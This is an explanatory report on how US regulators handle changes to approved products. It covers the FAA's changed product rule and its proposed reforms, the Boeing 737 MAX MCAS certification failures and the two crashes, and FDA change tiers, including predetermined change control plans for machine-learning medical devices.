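These examples are from the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (Advisory Circular 21.101-1B, 2016). Under this guidance, the FAA also treats an increase of more than 10% in an airliner's design weight or engine thrust as significant. A manufacturer can't avoid this limit by adding weight in small steps, because the FAA adds the increases together. If a manufacturer has already raised the weight by 4% and then 3% under the old standards, and now proposes another 5%, the FAA counts about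 12%.

The manufacturer must also group changes that depend on one another. For example, an aircraft redesigned to carry more passengers may need a longer fuselage, which adds weight and requires more thrust. The FAA assesses these changes together. It may assess a new cockpit separately, even if the manufacturer installs it at the same time, because carrying more passengers doesn't require one.

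The manufacturer proposes a classification, but the FAA decides whether the change is significant and which standards apply. An application for a change to an airliner is valid for five years. If the project takes longer, the manufacturer has to choose a later application date, which may bring in newer standards. Without this rule, a manufacturer could apply early to lock in the current standards.

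### Three changes to one airliner

Suppose a manufacturer certified a twin-engine airliner to 1995 standards and applies in 2026 to make three changes. All three are major, but FAA guidance puts them in different classes.

The manufacturer first wants to offer a different engine in the same position, with 6% more thrust. This change is not significant, because the increase is below 10% and the engine works on the same principle. The manufacturer can generally use the 1995 standards, but the FAA can require a newer standard if the old ones are inadequate. In the guidance's example, a manufacturer adds a flight-critical electronic display to an aircraft certified before standards existed for protecting such equipment from lightning. The display must meet the modern lightning standards even though the change isn't significant.

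The manufacturer also wants to lengthen the cabin. This change is significant, so the new section and everything it affects must meet the 2026 standards unless an exception applies. The affected areas include the existing cabin interior, even if the manufacturer does not modify it, because a longer cabin changes how people would evacuate and what forces they would experience in an emergency landing.

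Finally, the manufacturer wants to move the engines from the wings to the rear fuselage. The FAA calls this a "substantial" change. Under 14 CFR 21.19, a manufacturer needs a new type certificate when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to carry out a "substantially complete investigation of compliance". According to the guidance, this means most of the evidence behind the old certificate no longer applies. The whole aircraft must then meet current standards. A series of smaller changes can also add up to a substantial one.

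### Exceptions for significant changes

Even when a change is significant, the manufacturer can keep using older standards for areas it shows are unaffected by the change. A new fuel tank, for example, may change how fuel moves around the aircraft, so the old tanks can count as affected even though they are physically unchanged.

Another exception applies if meeting a newer standard would not "contribute materially" to safety. Suppose adding winglets requires a few new fasteners in the wing's fuel tanks. The fasteners have sealed caps, which give more protection against lightning than the old standard required but less than the new one requires. The FAA may accept them if the manufacturer shows that full compliance would add little safety. The manufacturer then has to keep the caps in the design. A good service record can also support this exception, unless the FAA wrote the new standard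 to fix a flaw in that design.

The impracticality exception covers standards that would make the aircraft safer, but at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. A manufacturer can't base its case on its size or finances, or on the cost of updating drawings and compliance documents. The FAA concedes that clear criteria are hard to give. The exception can also favour old designs, because the further a design is from meeting current standards, the more compliance may cost. The FAA can partly correct for this by considering what compliance would cost on a comparable new design.

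### The 2024 proposals

In April 2024 the FAA set up a committee to review these rules, in response to a 2020 law and recommendations from an international group of aviation authorities. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) delivered 14 recommendations in December, none of them binding on the FAA. The most important would give the FAA a more objective way to decide when a manufacturer needs a new type certificate. For an airliner, a change would be substantial if it affected at least three of five characteristics:

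| Characteristic | Examples of what would count |
|---|---|
| Main configuration | Moving the wings from the top of the fuselage to the bottom, or going from all metal to all composite |
| Airframe | Changing the fuselage length by more than 40% or the wing area by more than 30% |
| Systems | Accumulated changes with extensive effects on the overall architecture or on critical parts of the crew's controls and displays |
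| Propulsion | Using an engine that works on a different principle |
| Thrust or weight | Changing either by more than 45% |

The committee argued that no single measure is reliable. Thrust and weight rose by about 30% on Airbus's single-aisle airliners, with little change beyond a longer fuselage, and by as much as 87% on one Cessna jet. The committee thought neither aircraft needed a nearly complete re-examination. These cases suggest that thrust or weight alone is a poor test. But they are weaker evidence for the proposed thresholds, because they come from past decisions under guidance that the committee said had produced inconsistent results.

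The proposed test could also be more lenient than current guidance, under which moving the wings from the top of the fuselage to the bottom is a substantial change by itself. That redesign would probably affect other characteristics too, but the manufacturer would need a new certificate only if the number of affected characteristics reached three.

The result also depends on which earlier version the new one is compared with. If an airliner's maximum weight rises by 20% three times, each increase is well within the 45% limit, but the final maximum is 73% above the original. The international authorities wanted to compare each new version with a "reference type design", which is either the original or a later version that the manufacturer has fully checked against newer standards.

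The committee generally opposed using a separate reference design because it feared this would hinder product development, but it drafted its recommendations assuming the FAA would adopt one. It also proposed a five-year transition and an allowance for aircraft already near or over the new limits to grow by up to another 10% in measures such as weight and thrust. Its draft rule exempted certain safety improvements, special-purpose aircraft such as firefighting planes, and any other change the FAA found acceptable, which is so broad that the FAA could exempt almost anything.

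### The July 2026 addendum

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee wrote its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) after the FAA asked for more detail. In it, the committee accepted a compromise on reference designs. A manufacturer could establish a new reference design by showing that the whole aircraft met the standards in effect on a single date, without relying on older standards for any part. That date could be the original application date, even if the project overran and the change itself had to meet newer standards.

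The committee also dropped an earlier proposal that let practicality influence which areas counted as affected. The authorities had objected, and the committee agreed that a manufacturer should identify every affected area before asking for exceptions. A doubtful area counts as affected unless the manufacturer can show that it isn't. For example, a manufacturer fitting a new wing could measure strain along the fuselage to find where the loads are unchanged.

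The two groups still disagreed about new safety standards, which the authorities thought should sometimes make a change significant. If the FAA had adopted a new standard for cockpit alerts, for instance, a redesigned cockpit might no longer fit the assumptions behind the original certificate. The committee objected that if the change were classed as significant, every current standard would apply to the affected area, which could make useful upgrades too expensive. It wanted to judge significance only by the change itself, and to bar manufacturers from using inadequate older standards.

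The committee's approach is more targeted, but it shifts the burden of proof from the manufacturer to the FAA. The manufacturer has to justify using an older standard for a significant change, but for other changes someone at the FAA has to notice that the older standard is inadequate.

A 2024 law directed the FAA to propose a rule requiring public notice and comment before it grants an impracticality exception. In the addendum, the committee suggested posting the proposed exceptions on an FAA website.

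No member voted against either report:

| Vote | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 12 | 16 |
| Agreed, with a comment or exception | 11 | 6 |
| Disagreed | 0 | 0 |
| Didn't submit a ballot | 2 | 1 |

Some of the 2024 comments were critical. Textron Aviation's representative complained that members had too little time to review the report because it kept changing until just before the vote, and warned that some wording might not match what members meant. The Aircraft Electronics Association's representative thought the report concentrated on airliners and large manufacturers. He wanted more help for companies that modify other firms' aircraft and may lack critical data about the original design.

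Nearly all the voting members agreed, but they came from manufacturers, suppliers and their trade associations, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that the proposals are right. Regulators' objections don't appear in the vote because regulators took part as observers.

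## The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017, it approved the 737 MAX as a change to that design, so Boeing didn't need a new type certificate. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

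A year before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. It didn't update the system safety assessment it had written for the weaker version, and the FAA engineer who reviewed that assessment didn't know about the change. MCAS therefore kept a safety classification based on the earlier design.

### What MCAS was for

The MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling standards in tight turns at high speed. MCAS addressed this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to change the force pilots felt on the controls.

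Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed because the two versions differed in important ways. It also pointed out that the regulations had never accounted for using the stabiliser to change how the controls feel.

Boeing rated a malfunction of MCAS as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", so it had to show that the probability was no more than one in 10 million. Its assessment multiplied the chance of a malfunction by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. The malfunction itself could then be as likely as one in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The review team said this wasn't a standard approach. The approach is easier to defend for software that acts only in rare manoeuvres than for software that might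 act during an ordinary climb.

### The 2016 expansion

During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, according to a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

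Boeing then had to decide whether its safety assessment still applied. It judged that high speed was still the critical case and did not revise the assessment. This reasoning had some basis, because a given stabiliser movement has more effect at high speed. But the movement was no longer the same size, and MCAS could now act in slow, otherwise ordinary flight. In effect, Boeing screened out a change that needed a full evaluation.

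The investigations differ slightly on what Boeing redid. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the expanded software. But according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the Transportation Department's Inspector General described a revised hazard assessment from 2016. That assessment concluded that an unwanted activation of the software would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react.

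| Document | What Boeing did after expanding MCAS |
|---|---|
| Software requirements | Revised them twice |
| Hazard assessment | Revised it, but didn't submit it to the FAA |
| System safety assessment | Didn't update it |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Didn't update it; this was an internal document that the FAA didn't require |
| Certification plans | Didn't add the low-speed function |
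| Pilots' operating manual | Removed MCAS from it, with the FAA's approval |

Boeing was still updating the software in late 2016, so some of the final flight tests of the control system used the weaker version, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers didn't, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). One of those engineers, who reviewed the system safety assessment, recommended letting Boeing itself approve the system. The official who agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual thought it still worked as originally designed. The FAA didn't do its own detailed analysis until January 2019, after the first crash. Several of its engineers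 said they had not seen a full picture of how MCAS worked until then, The Columbian reported.

Some FAA staff knew about the expansion, so Boeing did not hide it from the whole agency, but the staff relying on the old safety assessment did not know. A company can tell a regulator about a change without telling the people there whose decisions depend on it.

### One sensor

The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. MCAS used only one at a time and didn't compare their readings, which could have revealed that one was wrong. If the sensor in use wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally.

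The certification process made this easy to miss because it focused on changes and the areas they affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS didn't affect them, so they fell outside that focus even though they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also look at "areas affecting a change".

Boeing's failure analysis had a similar gap. It covered only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed this combination as catastrophic before it added MCAS, so the new software couldn't make the rating worse and Boeing didn't update the analysis. But MCAS had made a much simpler failure, false readings from one sensor, far more dangerous.

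An alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the sensors disagreed also didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet, because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA's acting head later said that safety regulations hadn't required the alert, but that it had to work once it was part of the approved design. Like Millstone's reactor, these aircraft didn't match the description that the regulator had approved.

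### Four seconds

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with an unwanted activation of MCAS, and assumed they would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a problem and three to react. Unlike airline pilots on routine flights, test pilots know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

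Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. In a November 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". This was one pilot in one test, but it was a good reason to test more pilots. FAA rules didn't require Boeing to share the result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the four Boeing authorised representatives who knew about it had told the agency.

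Boeing also concluded that several activations would be no worse than one, because the pilot would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, "other then (sic) the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and gradually lose the aircraft's balance, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

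### Simulator training and delegation

Boeing had a large financial incentive to make the MAX seem familiar. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each MAX it delivered by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots moving from the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200, so the clause could have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

Boeing mentioned MCAS to FAA officials in 2012 and 2013 but focused on the larger engines and other differences, according to Insurance Journal (2020). At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with the plan.

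Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual hours after its managers approved the system's 2016 expansion. House staff couldn't establish whether the two decisions were coordinated. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, told them that when he approved the redesign he hadn't known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

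The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing over time. It had handed over 28 of 87 certification plans by late 2013, 79 of 91 by late 2016, and all of them by March 2017. It had originally kept the safety documents for MCAS, but later delegated those too. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that did the delegated work.

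Delegation put knowledgeable people where they could notice the danger. In 2015, one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, one raised concerns about repeated activation and false readings, but Boeing colleagues discounted them and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA. Boeing's procedures told the representatives to try to resolve problems inside the company first. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

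The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That seems likely, because a specialist reading about the expanded system would have had an obvious reason to question its reliance on a single sensor. To catch the problem at San Onofre, by contrast, a reviewer would have had to find an error in a computer model.

### The two crashes

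The House report draws on the final Indonesian accident report and an interim Ethiopian one. The day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the aircraft. On the next flight, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record in the maintenance entry that they had used the switches.

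The next crew therefore lacked an important clue. On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later, telling crews how to respond to a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 the aircraft flying Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had no known technical problems, but a sensor began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after several other authorities had already done so.

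### Did Boeing and the FAA follow the rules?

The accident reports give the best account of what happened on board and of Lion Air's poor maintenance record. The other investigations examined how the FAA came to approve the aircraft, and differed mainly over how much blame Boeing and the FAA deserved.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they decided that the MAX didn't need a new type certificate and determined which standards applied to it. FAA staff told the review team they had never doubted this. The team thought the rules handled separate changes well but not their cumulative effects or the way systems and pilots interact. It also asked the FAA to re-examine whether the MAX complied with three regulations.

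The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) first produced a timeline without recommendations. In its 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it found that the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover adding new technology to existing models, and that the Boeing staff who did certification work on the FAA's behalf weren't independent enough.

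The House report was harsher, accusing Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight", though it acknowledged that not every failure by Boeing's representatives to inform the FAA broke a rule. Sam Graves, the House committee's senior Republican, and his colleague Garret Graves drew a milder lesson from the 2020 timeline. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, they said officials had followed the process of the time but relied on assumptions that the FAA and Boeing now had to re-examine.

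The Republicans were right that bad assumptions were central to the accidents. A pilot who reliably responded in four seconds would probably have coped. But the 2013 minutes are hard to explain as an honest technical mistake, and the FAA couldn't challenge assumptions in documents it never received. If Boeing followed the process, the process let a company expand a system that could overpower the pilots, without updating the safety assessment behind the system's approval.

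### The 2020 act and the 2023 policy

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. The first two safety issues in the FAA (2021) return-to-service review were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activations. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the new FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

In late 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA "safety critical information", even when the agency has delegated the related work. This includes the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew, as well as handling problems that would break the rules if software didn't correct them. MCAS fits both descriptions. The manufacturer must also tell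 the FAA if a later design change or analysis would materially alter what it submitted.

The FAA's 2023 policy, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, bars manufacturers from approving such changes as minor. It gave delegated organisations six months to update their procedures.

The policy alone would not have caught the 2016 expansion, because Boeing was already seeking approval for the MAX as a major change. The FAA can also delegate its review of a major change. The act's disclosure duty addresses the failure more directly, because Boeing would have had to report the expansion when it altered its earlier description of MCAS. But someone at Boeing would still have had to recognise that the alteration was material, and in 2016 the company thought its safety assessment didn't need updating.

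The FAA also announced plans for milestones during certification to consider whether design changes were novel enough to need more scrutiny, according to AviTrader's *FAA implements stricter aircraft certification policy following Boeing 737 MAX crashes*. This could help when a system starts small and grows, as long as the FAA learns of the changes.

The rule for modified aircraft has been slower to change. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA update the rule to deal with new technology, and in June 2026 it still listed that recommendation as open. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee has proposed that manufacturers reassess throughout a project which areas a change affects.

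### Required upgrades and Boeing's authority in 2026

The FAA had let Boeing certify the MAX without a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The 2020 act set a deadline after which new aircraft would need such a system. But Boeing hadn't finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and wanted all its MAX cockpits to match.

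Congress waived the deadline in December 2022 and instead required two safety upgrades across the MAX fleet, according to AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications*. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which gives the aircraft a third source to compare with its two sensors. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification to retrofit their aircraft, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*.

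On 15 December 2025, the FAA published its plan for enforcing the required upgrades, *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes*. The law restricts the operation of MAX aircraft without the upgrades and the issue of airworthiness certificates for them. The compromise fixes the weakness that the crashes exposed but lets the old approach to cockpit warnings continue on new aircraft.

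The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. The agency says it "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). Boeing clearly had less freedom in these areas than in 2017, when the agency had delegated every certification plan for the first MAX to the company. But "directly reviewed" could include findings that Boeing's staff made and FAA engineers then checked, so the statement doesn't show how much of the work the agency did itself.

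## FDA reporting tiers and predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and many medical devices before companies can sell them. It sorts later changes into tiers according to how much harm they might do. The riskiest changes need prior approval, while companies can make the safest ones without it and report them later, or just keep a record. Device makers can also ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. The agency developed this option largely for software that learns from data.

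### Four tiers for approved drugs

Suppose a company that sells a cough syrup wants to make four changes to it. The drug rule, 21 CFR 314.70 (eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*), puts each change in a different tier. A "supplement" is an application to change an existing approval.

| Change to the syrup | When the company can sell the changed version |
|---|---|
| A new sweetener | After the FDA approves a supplement |
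| A new type of cap that doesn't affect the syrup's quality | 30 days after the FDA receives a supplement, unless the agency objects |
| A different bottle shape, holding the same amount | As soon as the FDA receives a supplement |
| Less colouring | Immediately, with a description in the next annual report |

The rule assigns tiers by a change's potential to harm the drug's quality in ways that matter for patients, which can be "substantial", "moderate" or "minimal". The two middle rows both cover moderate changes, but the FDA can exempt some categories from the 30-day wait.

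If the FDA doesn't respond within 30 days, the company can start selling syrup with the new cap, but the agency hasn't accepted the change. It can still reject the supplement later and order the company to stop. This is safer than the rule for nuclear quality programmes, under which 60 days of silence counts as acceptance. However, patients may already have used the product by the time the FDA finds a problem.

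The tier also depends on whether the change adds or removes a safeguard. A company that learns of a new side effect can usually add a warning on the day the FDA receives its supplement, but it usually needs prior approval to remove one. This makes sense because patients are at risk while a company waits for permission to warn them. A company can also add a quality test faster than it can drop one.

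Companies have to assess every change before selling the altered drug. Even if a company only reduces the amount of colouring, its annual report must describe the change, give its date and include data from any studies of its effects. The FDA receives more information about small changes than the NRC does, because reactor operators don't report the changes they screen out.

The drug rule also lets a company agree on tests with the FDA in advance. If the syrup maker expects to change its production process several times, it can submit a protocol listing the tests it will run after each change and the results it must achieve. If the FDA approves the protocol, it may put later changes of that type in a lower tier. The FDA must also approve any changes to the protocol.

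### Approved and cleared devices

Makers of the riskiest medical devices must show that a device is safe and effective to get premarket approval. Under 21 CFR 814.39, they then generally need approval of a supplement before making a change that affects the device's safety or effectiveness.

Some changes can take quicker routes. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes a "real-time" supplement for minor changes, which the company and the agency review together in a meeting. A company can also make certain safety improvements before the FDA approves the supplement. FDA guidance lists a new warning and an extra factory inspection step as examples. For changes to manufacturing methods, the company notifies the agency 30 days before making the change. If the agency finds the notice inadequate, it can require a supplement with a 135-day review, according to the FDA's *30-Day Notices,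 135-Day Premarket Approval (PMA) Supplements and 75-Day Humanitarian Device Exemption*.

Many other devices go through a lighter process called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The maker needs a new clearance for a major change in the device's intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness (21 CFR 807.81, as reproduced by FindLaw).

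In that phrase, "could" broadens the test to include effects that may never happen, while "significantly" narrows it by excluding small ones. FDA guidance on these decisions repeats the test, but the maker has to apply it. If the maker decides that a change doesn't need a new clearance, it documents the change internally and goes ahead.

The FDA checks these decisions mainly by inspecting companies and reading their files. It gets periodic reports of smaller changes to devices with premarket approval, but makers of cleared devices don't have to regularly send the agency a list of the changes they approved themselves. Inspectors may never learn of a bad decision if they don't open the right file.

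Olympus made one such decision about its redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass down a patient's throat to reach the small intestine. The company concluded that the redesign didn't need a new clearance and began selling it in the United States in 2010. The FDA later disagreed and asked for an application. While the agency was reviewing the application, American hospitals linked the scopes to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections, some of them fatal. The FDA cleared a modified design in January 2016.

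In 2018, Olympus pleaded guilty to failing to report infections properly and agreed to pay $85 million, but the case did not concern its decision about clearance. An earlier review might not have prevented the outbreaks, since other manufacturers' duodenoscopes also spread infections, but it would have let the FDA ask how hospitals would clean the new design.

### Why machine learning strained the tiers

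These rules suit products that change slowly. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) points out that traditional devices are often difficult to update, whereas software can be updated quickly and easily. A company might want to retrain a model every few months as it collects more patient data.

Retraining is also harder to classify than most changes. An engineer who replaces a battery knows roughly what the new one might affect, but the effects of retraining often can't be predicted from the change itself, so the company has to test the model to find out which patients' results have changed. Almost any retraining "could" therefore significantly affect safety. If each round needs a new application, a company may reasonably decide to stop retraining.

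When the FDA issued its final guidance on change plans in December 2024, AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms couldn't adapt, Healthcare Dive reported. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that a locked model's accuracy still gradually declines as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change. For example, a model trained on images from one generation of scanners may do worse on images from the next. The usual assumption in change control, that a product left alone stays as safe as when the regulator approved it, is therefore weaker for these devices.

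The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper. In December 2022 Congress gave them a firm legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a company doesn't need a supplement or a new clearance for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The device must keep its intended use, and a cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA can require the plan to include performance standards, labelling, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

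### What a plan contains

The FDA gives the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) and issued a new version under the same title in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August version as having the same three parts and worked examples as the December one. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that ignored it would have to persuade the FDA to accept another approach.

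The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the company intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. For example, a plan might propose retraining the model to miss fewer misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and give a target for the improvement. A description such as "improve the algorithm" would be too vague.

The description also specifies whether people will install the updates or the software will update itself, how often updates will happen, and whether every device will get the same version. A hospital could, for example, have its own version, retrained on data from its own patients. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but warns that they are more complex, and it suggests limiting how far the software can change itself.

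A plan can cover improvements to a device's overall performance, new sources of data such as another brand of camera, and sometimes better performance for a particular group of patients. It generally can't cover a change to the device's indications, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA left some "wiggle room" on indications, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small change FDA's final predetermined change control plan PCCP guidance ditches ML* (2025). The guidance's example of a change that may be allowed is specifying use with an additional device.

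The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will make and test each change:

| Part of the protocol | What the company specifies in advance |
|---|---|
| Data management | Which patients' data it will collect, how it will establish the correct answers, and how it will keep test data separate from training data |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model can change, and what will trigger retraining |
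| Performance evaluation | The tests, statistical methods and pass marks |
| Update procedures | How it will install updates, inform users, and monitor the device afterwards |

Keeping the test data separate matters because a model can do well on cases it has already seen without getting better at new ones. The FDA also says test data should generally come from hospitals or other sites that did not supply the training data.

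If an update fails its tests, the company must record the failure and must not release the update. It can test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Otherwise, it could keep retesting until the update passed by luck.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. It also has to discuss how the changes affect one another and what happens if the company makes all of them. For example, retraining a skin-lesion model and allowing it to run on more phones might each be safe, but the retrained model could be less accurate on images from one phone's camera.

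### The patient monitor example

The guidance describes intensive care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The predetermined change control plan allows this if the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did.

The guidance leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points. The company collects new data, retrains the model and tests it on patients it hasn't seen. The retrained software raises far fewer false alarms and detects 89% of emergencies. If the test included enough patients for the company to be statistically confident that the true rate is above 88%, the company can release the update without asking the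 FDA. It updates the labelling, tells hospitals and files its evidence.

The comparison with the original software matters more with each update. Suppose the plan compared each version only with the previous one, and every update lowered the detection rate by 1.5 points. The rate would fall from 90% to 88.5%, then 87%, then 85.5%, and every update would pass. This kind of gradual decline is called "bio-creep", and *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* studied how approval policies for updates could control it. Under the FDA's guidance, the company compares the new version with both the original and the previous version.

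In the guidance's second scenario, the company retrains the model and finds that it can now predict that a patient will become unstable. The false-alarm and detection rates are unchanged. The company wants to advertise the new ability, but it needs a new submission because the plan didn't include prediction or a method for testing it.

The update might well save lives, but the FDA has never considered how far ahead the software must predict a crisis, or what harm could result if doctors treat a patient who would have been fine.

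A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the company doesn't follow the protocol. In another example from the guidance, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but can't use the method it had promised for establishing the correct answers. It uses a different method, so it needs a new submission. If a company could change that method after seeing the model's results, it could make a poor model look good. The requirement resembles the reactor rule on methods of evaluation.

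If a company releases a significant change outside its plan without the FDA's permission, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded". It is then illegal to ship between states, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction.

At least one company has published an account of a real update. Its software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, and the FDA authorised it together with a predetermined change control plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the company had to check that the software hadn't become worse for particular groups of patients.

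### Changing the plan

The FDA expects that a company will generally need a new submission to change its plan. Without this requirement, a company whose update failed could lower the pass mark and release the update anyway. The agency recommends sending a summary of the revisions and, where practical, a version of the plan with tracked changes. If the device has hardly changed, the FDA will focus its review on the plan.

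The device law also sets the baseline for comparison when a company's predicate has a predetermined change control plan. The company must compare its new device with the version the FDA cleared, before any updates made under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

This protection has a gap. When a company later applies for a different change, it summarises the updates it has made under the plan so that the FDA understands the current device, but the FDA doesn't intend to check again whether those updates were adequate. This saves work, and it's reasonable if the company followed the plan. If the company made a mistake that the summary doesn't reveal, though, the FDA could clear a new version that contains the mistake, and that version would become the next baseline.

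### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have predetermined change control plans, though estimates vary. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 (16.7%) of 168 AI devices from 2024 alone, including 15 in radiology.

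A third study, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, used data up to April 2026 and found plans for 34 of 870 radiology AI devices, about 4%. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025, so it cleared at most 12 in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the 15 that the previous study counted for that year.

Inconsistent FDA records may partly explain why the estimates differ. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the agency's database and the device's public summary didn't match, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancies by hand. The lower figures seem more plausible to me as a rough guide, but only because two larger samples support them. Even by the highest figure, more than four in five devices have no plan.

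Predetermined change control plans in radiology mostly cover retraining, compatibility with more equipment, and refinements to the algorithm. Dabek and colleagues found that companies disclosed a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74%, and an impact assessment for 72%. Companies most often planned to notify users by changing the labelling or instructions, which a busy doctor might not reread.

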